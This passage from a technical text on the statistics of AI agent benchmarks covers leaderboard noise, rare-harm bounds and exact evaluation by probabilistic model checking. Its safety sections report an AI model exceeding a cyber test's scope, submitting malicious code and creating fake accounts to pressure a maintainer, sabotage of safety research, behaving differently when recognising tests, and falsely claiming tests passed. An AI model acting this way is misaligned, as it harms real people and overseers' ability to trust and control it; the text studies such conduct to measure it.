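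The last premise concerns the number of comparisons. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a test at the 5% level would declare two or three pairs different, on average, even if all ten agents were equally good. Readers also tend to look at the widest gaps. For agents that score about 79% on 500 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a paired difference. The highest and lowest scores of ten equally good agents would then differ by about 4 points on average. A gap of 3.6 points is significant for one pair chosen in advance, but the widest of 45 gaps must reach about 5.8 points. Intervals widened to account for multiple comparisons are called simultaneous intervals.

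Huang's procedure gives each pair one of five labels, and reports the first that applies:

- *unsupported*: one agent lacks runs on part of the target population;
- *verifier-sensitive*: expert labels and automatic labels choose different winners;
- *underpowered*: the interval includes zero, or the estimated gap is below the margin;
- *target-sensitive*: the conclusion depends on the mix of tasks;
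- *stable*: none of these problems applies.

In simulations with known answers, the procedure chose the right label in 95.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario. A simpler version, which ignored sampling error when assessing the effect of the task mix, identified a clear winner only 84.3% of the time.

### The ten highest scores on SWE-bench Verified

Huang applied the procedure to the ten highest of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, weighting each project equally and using a 2-point margin. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, 5 were stable and 1 was target-sensitive. With simultaneous intervals, no pair had a difference distinguishable from zero.

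Two features of the analysis make pairs harder to separate. The ten submissions have similar scores, so pairs from the whole leaderboard would be easier to separate. Weighting projects equally also adds noise, because a few lucky results in a project with few tasks can move the average a lot. The interval for Live-SWE-agent's reweighted score runs from 69.0% to 83.3%, or about 7 points either way, while the standard formula gives 3.6 points either way for its ordinary score. A user interested in the benchmark's own mix of tasks could therefore probably separate more of the 45 pairs, though not two submissions that differ by two tasks.

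The wide intervals are also why only one pair was target-sensitive. Equal weighting changed the estimated gap by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs and by at least 5 points in 7, but the reweighted scores are so uncertain that most of these changes can't be distinguished from chance.

### Why "unresolved" does not mean "equal"

An interval that includes zero also includes many other values. If A leads B by 2 points with a standard error of 1.8, the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5. The data are compatible with no difference, a small lead for B, or a 5-point lead for A, which many buyers would pay for.

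Showing that two agents are equal for practical purposes takes a separate test. The tester chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and checks whether the whole interval for the difference in scores (by convention a 90% interval) lies inside it. On 500 tasks with a standard error of 1.8 points, a 90% interval extends 3 points either way, so even identical scores would not establish equality within 2 points. Establishing it would take more than 1,100 tasks if the observed scores were identical, and more if they differed.

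The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* confuses failing to find a difference with showing that there is none. It analyses 26 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. Treating the 52,104 attempts as independent would have halved the intervals. The post also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs declared different. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 were unresolved, as were 23% of all 325 pairs. These results are useful, but the post calls the unresolved pairs "statistically equivalent" without having tested for equivalence. It then advises readers to concentrate on choosing a scaffold instead of choosing between the top two agents. The scaffold may well matter more, since Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four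 of them, but that does not show that the top two agents are equally good.

Huang's word "underpowered" has a related weakness, because it covers both a pair with a wide interval and a pair whose gap is known precisely but is below 2 points. More tasks would help in the first case but would only confirm that the gap is small in the second.

The share of unresolved pairs varies widely between leaderboards. The Terminal-Bench rows below come from the LessWrong post and the others from Huang.

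| Comparison | Pairs | Not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, ten highest scores, each pair separately | 45 | 40 |
| The same ten, all pairs at once | 45 | 45 |
| tau2-bench, four systems | 6 | 6 |
| AgentRewardBench, four systems | 6 | 2 |
| DataAgentBench, public systems | 28 | 10 |
| Open Agent, twelve highest scores | 66 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, neighbours in the ranking | 25 | 24 |
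| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all pairs | 325 | about 75 |

The fraction of leaderboard differences that are noise depends on the number of tasks, how far apart the agents are and which pairs are counted, as the last two rows show for the same data. The methods of analysis also differ. Open Agent's zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Open Agent publishes only total scores for each benchmark. The analysis could therefore check whether a lead persisted across groups of tasks, but it could not measure the noise from individual tasks.

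### A Terminal-Bench comparison worked through

Many leaderboards print a ± figure after each score, and the conclusions it supports depend on what it means. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, at 87.4% ± 1.8, and Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, at 83.8% ± 2.3. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and the command on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard specifies five attempts at each, for a total of 445. Out of 445 attempts, the scores correspond to 389 and 373 successes.

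Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page describes the ± as a 95% confidence interval, while the page for Terminal-Bench 4.0 describes it as a margin reflecting variance from run to run. Both descriptions can be correct if the interval covers prediction noise but not noise from the choice of tasks. The published interval for GPT-6 Astra supports this reading, because ±1.8 points is too narrow to include noise from the choice of tasks. A 95% interval that included it would be ±3.1 points even if all 445 attempts had been at different tasks, which would make that noise as small as possible.

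On this reading, the standard errors from prediction noise are 0.9 and 1.2 points. Subtracting the prediction variance of one attempt from its total variance leaves data noise of about 2.9 points for each agent, two to three times the prediction noise. The uncertainty in the 3.6-point difference depends on whether the reader cares about these 89 tasks or about similar ones, and on how much the same tasks are hard for both agents.

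| Conclusion about | Difference with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| these 89 tasks | 3.6 ± 2.9 |
| similar tasks, if the agents' success rates correlate at 0.8 across tasks | 3.6 ± 4.6 |
| similar tasks, if they correlate at 0.5 | 3.6 ± 6.3 |
| similar tasks, if they do not correlate | 3.6 ± 8.5 |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI very probably does better than Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on these 89 tasks. For similar tasks, the interval for the difference would exclude zero only if the correlation between the two agents' per-task results were above about 0.93. Calculating this correlation requires the results for each task, not just the leaderboard's totals.

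Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results of October 2026 put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, both in the same scaffold. These percentages match 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts, so the two models differ by one success. Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard has Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 0.6 points, while Terminal-Bench's own has GPT-5.5 ahead by 0.3. Snorkel AI comments on version 2.0 that "rank order is real, but the gaps are smaller than they look", but intervals as wide as these leave the order of closely ranked models in doubt.

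Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 61.8%. The difference is 3.0 ± 4.2 points, counting only prediction noise, so it is unclear which model is better even on these 66 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, released four months before Opus 5.5, scored 23.6%. Its 41-point gap to Opus 5.5 is larger than the noise under any reasonable calculation, since even an interval that ignores both the pairing and the repeated attempts is only about ±15 points.

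Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks spreads the scores out but hardly helps to tell two agents apart. Tasks that both agents always solve add nothing to the difference in their number of successes, so removing them increases the difference in success rates and its standard error by nearly the same proportion.

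### A first place that holds

Some rankings are much more reliable. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 107 small benchmarks from records of agents at work. Most test for one kind of undesirable behaviour each, such as leaking a password or claiming that tests passed without running them. A model receives the record up to the point where the original agent misbehaved, then writes the next turn. Three judge models score this turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

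Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 33.5%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 29.3%. Min and colleagues drew 5,000 new sets of 107 benchmarks from the originals and ranked nine models on each set. Opus came first in 99.9% of the sets. They were right to draw whole benchmarks rather than individual items, because items that test the same behaviour are related.

Opus scored 4.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.6 points. That interval excludes zero even though the intervals for the two models' own scores overlap widely, at 28.7% to 38.2% for Opus and 24.8% to 34.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pairing narrows the interval for the difference because both models tend to score low on the same benchmarks. The published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.86 between their scores. Without pairing, the interval would have been 4.2 ± 6.6 points, which includes zero.

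The other eight models form two groups of four. GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest-scoring model in the upper group, leads the top model in the lower group by 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4. Differences between neighbouring models within each group cannot be distinguished from noise. The data therefore support three tiers but not a full ranking of all nine models.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the three judges, but it stayed first when Min and colleagues removed the scores it gave, and under every alternative passing rule they tried. Changing the outcome being measured affects the comparison more. A response must handle the situation well to pass, and many fail without showing the undesirable behaviour. That behaviour appeared in 32.7% of Opus's failed responses and 29.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Multiplying by the failure rates gives about 22% of all responses for both models, so they seem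 to misbehave about equally often, even though Opus leads by 6.3 points in appropriate responses.

Even when the average difference between two models is larger than the noise, the lower-scoring model can do better on particular behaviours. Kimi K3 scored more than 10 points below Opus overall, but when an error message specified the correction to make, Kimi K3 applied it properly 57.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for Opus.

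### How many tasks a decision needs

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so testers would like to stop once they know which agent is ahead. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks with some of the results hidden. At each stage, a bootstrap rule either named a conclusion or left the pair unresolved. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if three conditions held:

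- the rule contradicted the full benchmark in no more than 5% of cases;
- it rarely reached a conclusion before seeing a fair number of tasks from each group, such as each software project;
- it left no more than 25% of comparisons unresolved.

When even a one-task lead counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and 25% were enough on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks, did not meet the conditions even at 95%.

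The reasons for the two high figures seem to differ. On SWE-bench Lite, many pairs are so close that one task can decide which agent is ahead. There, 55% of the tasks were enough when only leads of more than 5 points counted, and 35% were enough with a 10-point threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, the cause is more likely the requirement to see enough tasks from every project before drawing a conclusion. Close scores cannot be the main reason, because the figure was 90% at all three thresholds even though 54 of the 78 pairs differ by more than 10 points. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule made few mistakes but left 94% of comparisons unresolved.

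The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as running the full benchmark, but this subset always missed part of the required coverage and detected neither of the two leads of more than 10 points.

In all these figures, a partial run counts as successful if it gives the same result as the completed benchmark, even when that result is one agent leading by a single lucky task. The study therefore shows how much of a benchmark a tester can skip without changing the result, but it doesn't measure how likely that result is to hold on new tasks.

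### Why rare harms are harder to compare

Capability scores usually lie in the middle of the scale, where each run provides some evidence about the success rate. But if an agent rarely causes harm, nearly all its runs end without harm, and a tester may not see any.

Suppose an agent does harm with probability p in each run, independently. The probability of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

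(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without harm, the upper 95% confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n.

| Runs, all without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful runs per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
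| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Lowering the bound below one in a million would take three million clean runs. Importance sampling can sometimes estimate the probability of very rare outputs with far fewer runs.

The bound also assumes that the tested runs resemble the ones that matter. Three hundred runs might consist of 30 repeats in each of ten scenarios. If the agent always does harm in some scenarios and never in others, the repeats add no information, and n is 10. Finding no harm in ten scenarios is compatible with harm in up to 26% of the scenarios they were drawn from.

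Comparing two agents is even harder. If neither does harm in 300 runs, both have the same upper bound of 1%, but one could still be many times more dangerous than the other. If instead one agent does harm k times and the other never does, in equal numbers of runs, we can test whether the difference could be chance. If their true rates were equal, each harmful run would be equally likely to come from either agent, so the probability that all k came from the same one would be 2 × (½)ᵏ. This is 6.3% for five harmful runs and 3.1% for six. Five harmful runs against none is therefore not significant at the 5% level, but six against none is, whether each agent ran 300 times or 30,000. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 runs would need about 6,000 runs, on average, to do harm six times.

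The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether advanced models would sabotage AI safety research. It saw no spontaneous attempt by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7. This puts an upper bound on each model's rate of such attempts, about three divided by the number of independent runs, but does not show which model's rate is lower. The institute warned that it had tested few scenarios and that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

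The same research found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Whether a doubling exceeds the noise depends on the number of harmful runs. If both agents had the same number of runs, ten harmful runs against five could easily be chance, because two equally risky agents would split 15 harmful runs at least that unevenly 30% of the time. A doubling becomes statistically significant at about 28 harmful runs against 14.

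### Scenarios, repeats and intervals in safety tests

Other safety tests produce harm often enough to measure, and the number of scenarios usually limits their precision. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents in simulated workplaces, combining 210 tasks with 16 sets of conditions for 3,360 cases. The conditions varied how an agent's supervisor treated it, what messages fellow agents sent it and what its long-term memory contained. Agents disclosed restricted information in 16.5% of cases when none of these influences was harmful, 60.1% when two were and 50.3% when all three were.

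The rise of almost 44 points is far larger than the noise. Not every task offers an opportunity for disclosure, but even if only 50 did, the 95% interval would be about ±17 points, ignoring both the pairing and the use of six models. The fall of 9.8 points, from 60.1% to 50.3%, is less certain. If we treat tasks as the unit and ignore pairing, the interval is ±9.5 points if all 210 tasks count and ±14 if 100 do. Pairing the same tasks across conditions would probably narrow these intervals. Luo and colleagues present the drop as one of their main findings, but it is worth confirming before anyone builds a theory on it.

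*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 cases in which an early mistake, such as booking tickets on a guess about who is travelling, can lead to a harmful result. The cases come from only 65 scenarios, about nine per scenario. For two agents that each behave safely about half the time, the difference in scores would have a 95% interval of about ±4 points if the cases were independent. The interval would widen to ±7.5 points with a moderate correlation of 0.3 between cases from the same scenario, and to ±12 if all cases from a scenario turned out the same way. A lead of 5 points would therefore be convincing only if the cases were independent, so a comparison of these agents should resample scenarios instead of cases.

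The most serious agent-safety result of 2026 came from a small number of runs. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

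One run is enough to show that a model can behave this way, so the statement in UK AISI's first account that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" needs no confidence interval. An estimate of how often it happens does. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%), with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%.

Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported 10 such runs among 122 across several models. If the 122 include the 43 by Mythos 5, the other models had 1 such run in 79. If all the models had the same rate, a split at least this extreme would occur about once in 3,000 times, so the difference is much larger than chance variation between individual runs would explain. It might not carry over to other tests, because Anthropic describes only one exercise, and repeating it measures only prediction noise.

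In October 2026 UK AISI published a follow-up based on simulated replays of the incident. Its technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The abstract reports these findings without rates and adds that other companies' models behaved similarly. The word "frequently" is enough to establish that the problem exists, but readers would need rates to compare one model with another.

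UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. This is a claim that two rates are about equal, so its strength depends on the number of replays. If the model attacked about half the time, 50 replays with the warning and 50 without would give a 95% interval of ±20 points for the difference, so the test could miss a large protective effect. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 770 replays of each kind.

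## Solving for a policy's value instead of sampling it

Monte Carlo evaluation would need about 6,160 rollouts of each of the two disk-clearing policies to tell their harm rates apart. Because the policies' environment is finite, a tester who knows the model's action probabilities can instead calculate both rates from a small system of equations.

### Building the induced Markov chain

The tester starts by describing the task's first state in a prompt, using the same words the agent would see during a run. The tester then reads the probability of each action from the model's output probabilities. If an action's name has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

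The tester then looks up which states can follow each action and repeats the procedure for every new state, until there are none left. States that the agent can never reach do not appear, which often saves most of the work. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give this procedure as a short recursive program for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. For a policy that chooses at random, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is an average over the actions:

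P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

These probabilities define the induced Markov chain, which consists of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, with no choices left. The disk-clearing policies give the following chains.

| From | to Checked | to Success | to Harm | to Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, policy A | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Start, policy B | 0.92 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
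| Checked, both policies | 0.15 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

For example, policy A deletes at Start with probability 0.05, and a deletion there does harm with probability 0.4, so the chain moves from Start to Harm with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Building the chain takes two prompts per policy, one for Start and one for Checked. The other three states end the run, so the agent makes no choice in them.

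### Solving the disk-clearing example

Let v(s) be the expected return from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v = r + Pv

Here r(s) is the average reward for the next step, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states in which the run continues. The value of a state is therefore the average reward for the next step plus the average value of the state that follows. If rewards are discounted, the discount factor multiplies the second term.

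To calculate a harm rate, the tester gives a reward of 1 for entering Harm and 0 for everything else. Then r(s) is the probability of doing harm in the next step, and v(s) is the probability of ever doing harm from s. For Checked, the equation is

v(Checked) = 0.008 + 0.15 v(Checked)

so v(Checked) = 0.008/0.85 = 0.00941. Substituting this into the equations for Start gives

v_A(Start) = 0.020 + 0.90 × 0.00941 = 0.0285

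v_B(Start) = 0.012 + 0.92 × 0.00941 = 0.0207

Solving the same chains with a different reward gives other quantities. A reward of 1 for entering Success gives the success rate, and a reward of 1 for every action gives the average length of a run.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.85% | 2.07% |
| Success | 86.86% | 87.52% |
| Stops without deleting | 10.29% | 10.41% |
| Average number of actions | 2.06 | 2.08 |

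Sampling 6,160 rollouts of each policy, at about two actions per rollout, would take about 25,500 model calls and still leave a one-in-five chance of missing the difference in harm. Solving the equations takes four calls and identifies the safer policy with certainty.

They also show where the harm comes from. Of policy A's 2.85%, 2 percentage points come from deleting without looking and 0.85 points from mistakes after an inspection. If d is the probability of deleting at Start and the probability of stopping there remains 0.05, the harm rate is 0.0089 + 0.39d. Each percentage point increase in d therefore adds about 0.4 points of harm, and an agent that always looked before deleting would do harm in 0.89% of runs.

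An environment with a thousand states gives a thousand equations, which a computer solves in the same way. The equations have a single solution as long as every run is certain to end.

Many evaluations stop the agent after a fixed number of steps. In that case, the tester works backwards from the end. With no steps left, the agent can do no further harm, so v₀ = 0. The value with k + 1 steps left follows from the value with k:

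vₖ₊₁ = r + Pvₖ

For Checked, this gives harm rates of 0.008, 0.0092, 0.00938 and 0.009407 with one, two, three and four actions left, respectively. A limit of three actions in total would lower policy A's harm rate from 2.85% to 2.83%. Without a limit, the sequence approaches 0.00941, the solution of the equations, and each further step removes 85% of the remaining error.

### Probabilistic model checking

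Engineers have long used such calculations to verify communication protocols and control systems, under the name of probabilistic model checking. The tester describes the environment in a formal language and states a property of interest. A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the probability that the property holds. ("Model" here means the mathematical description of the system, not a language model.)

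The simplest properties are reachability probabilities, which give the chance that the chain ever enters a given set of states. The harm rate of a disk-clearing policy is one example, written in a model checker as P(F harm), where F stands for "finally". Other properties also restrict the route, such as an "until" property for the probability that a robot reaches its goal without colliding with anything on the way. This probability cannot be calculated from the goal rate and collision rate alone.

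A model checker can also search for the best policy, which is a different problem from evaluating a given one. The equation for the best achievable value replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

v*(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′)]

In the disk-clearing example, an agent can achieve the highest possible success rate, 99%, by inspecting once and then deleting. The lowest possible harm rate is zero, from stopping immediately, and the highest is 40%, from deleting immediately. These figures describe the environment and require no model calls. No agent in this environment can do harm more than 40% of the time, but these limits don't determine how often policy A does harm.

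The two calculations can give very different answers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) analyses a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. That policy picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.7726, while a policy optimised only for picking cherries does so with probability 0.9121. A tester who wants the winning policy's cherry probability but forgets to fix the policy will get 0.9121 instead of 0.7726.

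### What "exact" means

Such a calculation is exact in the sense that it has no sampling error. Small numerical errors remain because computers round their results and many programs solve the equations by repeated approximation. The disk-clearing example is small enough to solve in fractions, which gives policy A a harm rate of exactly 121/4250.

Storm's default target precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the computed winning probability in the orchard game was 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. At the default setting, three solution methods agreed to within 10⁻⁶.

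Approximation can also be very inaccurate without warning. The usual method, value iteration, applies the step-by-step formula above repeatedly until the result almost stops changing. Suppose an agent at Checked deletes with probability 0.00001 at each step and otherwise inspects again. It will delete eventually, so its harm rate is 1%. But the first iteration changes the estimate only from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops when the change is below a millionth would stop there, with an answer 100,000 times too small.

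*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes this fault and corrects it by also computing the probability that the target is still within reach after k steps. In this example that probability is 0.99999 after one step, so the program must continue. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides code that approaches the answer from above and below, with a computer-checked proof that also covers rounding errors. Testers can avoid the problem by using such a method, or by solving the equations directly when there are only a few thousand states.

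### Five small models in three environments

Model checking of language agents is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agent behaviour, found no study in its collection that applied PRISM-style checking to an agent's plans. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), which is outside that collection, presents a tool that builds the Markov chain induced by a language model and passes it to Storm.

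The tool turns each reachable state into a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts an action from the reply and adds the states that action can lead to. If the reply contains no valid action, the tool can substitute a default. Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed and treated each model's single reply as its policy in that state.

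The researchers tested five open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in three environments. In Taxi, harm means running out of fuel. In Stock Market, a simple trading simulation, it means going bankrupt. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice towards a goal, and harm means falling through a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. For comparison, they also used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network for each environment.

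The table gives the probability of harm, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
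| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Four of the models did hardly better on the ice than an agent that picks directions at random, for which the same equations give a harm probability of 0.986. The models were small even in 2025, so these results are now of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do, and the study's lasting contribution is its method.

In Taxi, the language models' chains have as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor and the harm probability can only be 0 or 1. The prompt gave only the taxi's position and fuel and told the model to avoid running out of fuel, so a result of 0 does not show whether any passenger arrived. DeepSeek-R1's result of 0 is even weaker evidence because two of its replies contained no valid action.

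The language models took nearly all the computing time. Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for the 691 states of Stock Market, about one second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The trained networks took at most five seconds in any environment.

#### What the exact calculation saved

On Frozen Lake, the harm rate is 0.97 for Llama 3.2 and 0.96 for Gemma 3n. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between such rates, with 80% power at the 5% level, would take about 5,300 rollouts of each model. The exact calculation needed each model's answers in at most 17 states.

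Much of this saving comes from querying each model only once per state, not from solving equations. The models' answers were fixed, so a tester could have stored them and simulated 5,300 rollouts without any further model calls. Solving the equations also removes the sampling error those rollouts would leave, which matters most when harm is rare or two policies are nearly equal. But when the model is slow and the simulator is fast, storing the answers gives most of the benefit without a model checker.

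#### Why Mistral never fell in

Mistral could reach only four states on Frozen Lake, so its harm probability of 0 is probably not the best result in the table, even though it is far below the trained network's 0.18. The grid has 16 cells, numbered row by row from 0 to 15, with the start at 0, holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12, and the goal at 15.

The only policy that fits these figures is to choose UP every time. In the top row, an upward move hits the edge of the grid and leaves the agent in place, while a slip moves it left or right. The agent therefore moves among cells 0 to 3 forever. The two corner cells have two possible successors each and the two middle cells have three each, which gives the ten transitions that Gross and colleagues report. Any other choice in the top row risks moving the agent down, and from there no safe policy stays within four cells.

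Mistral's probability of falling in is 0 only because it never goes anywhere. Its probability of reaching the goal is also 0, which a second query on the same chain would show without further model calls. The trained network falls in 18% of the time and reaches the goal the other 82%, the best success rate any policy can achieve on this lake.

Because the run never ends, the equations for the probability of harm have infinitely many solutions, and assigning the same value to all four cells always satisfies them. Model checkers resolve this by first finding the states that cannot reach the target and setting their probability to 0.

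A harm rate therefore needs to be read alongside a success rate. In the disk-clearing example, an agent that always stops immediately would have a harm rate of zero without freeing any space. The zeros in Stock Market are similarly hard to interpret, because a trader who never buys stock can't go bankrupt, and the study does not report how often each model reached its target of 50 units of capital.

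### Policies that choose at random

Fixing the seed replaces a random policy with one of the many fixed policies it could produce. Using the model's probabilities avoids this. The earlier technical obstacle to doing so is gone, because Ollama can now return probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used such probabilities in *Stateful CARS* to test a method for sampling only runs that obey a set of rules. In their simulated customer-service task, an agent takes up to six actions. Each time, it can authenticate the customer, check who owns the order, read the record, issue a refund or stop. A valid run contains exactly one refund and meets all the conditions for it, such as a check that confirms ownership.

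The researchers listed every possible sequence of actions and added up the probabilities of the valid ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B choosing actions at temperature 1, the probability of a valid run was 0.00017. The calculation took 1,365 passes through the model, one for each partial sequence of actions. Monte Carlo evaluation would need about 590,000 rollouts to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. However, the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task, so listing them all is practical only for short tasks.

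When there are too many possibilities to list, a tester can leave out the least likely and record their total probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this to a small language model that plans the manufacture of mechanical parts. Each state is the text written so far. Because the text only gets longer, the chain of states has no loops, and a single backward pass solves it without the error of repeated approximation.

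They followed every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and dropped paths whose total probability fell below 0.0001. The result is an interval instead of a single number:

P(kept paths with the property) ≤ true probability ≤ P(kept paths with the property) + P(dropped paths)

If 2% of the probability lies on kept paths that end in harm and 3% on dropped paths, the true harm rate is between 2% and 5%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range is certain to contain the true rate, apart from rounding error. Even if no kept path ends in harm, the true rate could be as high as the total probability of the dropped paths.

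One version of the planning model produced the correct sequence for every part in its test set when it always chose the most likely token. But it placed over 9% of its probability on other sequences, which would appear in use if the model sampled its tokens. Spieker and colleagues built 37,554 chains, one for each combination of test part and model version, and ran seven queries on each using a single laptop-class processor.

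### Policies written by language models

In November 2026, one of the same researchers used model checking to test policies that language models had written (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro an environment's program code and asked each to write the weights of a small neural network that would act in it. The networks had between 100 and about 1,600 weights, which the language models wrote directly as numbers, without any training. Storm then computed each network's probability of success and compared it with the best any policy could achieve.

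The tasks were Frozen Lake, a version of Taxi with two deliveries (8,560 states) and Stock Market (14,551 states). Each language model had three attempts at each task. At the first check, all 18 networks came within 0.0001 of the best achievable probability, which is 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two.

These results differ sharply from the 2025 results, but the two studies set different tasks. The earlier models chose each move from a description of the current position, while the later ones wrote a policy in advance from the complete rules. Frozen Lake is also a well-known exercise, and Gross could not rule out that the models had seen solutions to it in training.

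Knowing the best achievable value makes a score easier to interpret. For example, an 82% success rate on Frozen Lake leaves no room for improvement, because the slippery ice makes the 18% failure rate unavoidable under any policy.

The study also shows why the share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for a policy's value. Two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Taxi networks preferred an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet both completed the two deliveries with probability 1, because their mistakes occurred in states that did not affect the outcome.

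The opposite happened with a stricter requirement, that the taxi complete both deliveries without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 although it preferred an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then revised the weights using a list of the states the network had got wrong. This raised the share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After receiving the model checker's result, DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected the network, and the probability returned to 1.

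Sampling would also have exposed that failure, since a policy that never succeeds fails in its first rollout. Confirming the successes would have taken many more rollouts. Showing that a success rate is within 0.0001 of 1 takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure, by the rule of three. Measuring Frozen Lake's 0.822 to within 0.0001 would take about 56 million rollouts.

An exact result still covers only the environment the tester specified. When Gross tested the six two-delivery networks on a version of Taxi with three deliveries, four networks completed all three deliveries with probability 1, and the other two networks did so with probability 0. Those two failed after the second delivery, in states where the original task would already have ended.

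## The conditions an exact answer depends on

The calculation of policy A's harm rate relies on four facts about the disk-clearing example. The agent chooses afresh at every step, and its choice depends only on the current state. The tester can read the probability of each action from the model's output and knows how the environment responds to each action. Few language agents meet all four conditions. When a condition fails, the equations usually still have a solution, but it may be the value for a different agent or a different environment.

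### Frozen seeds

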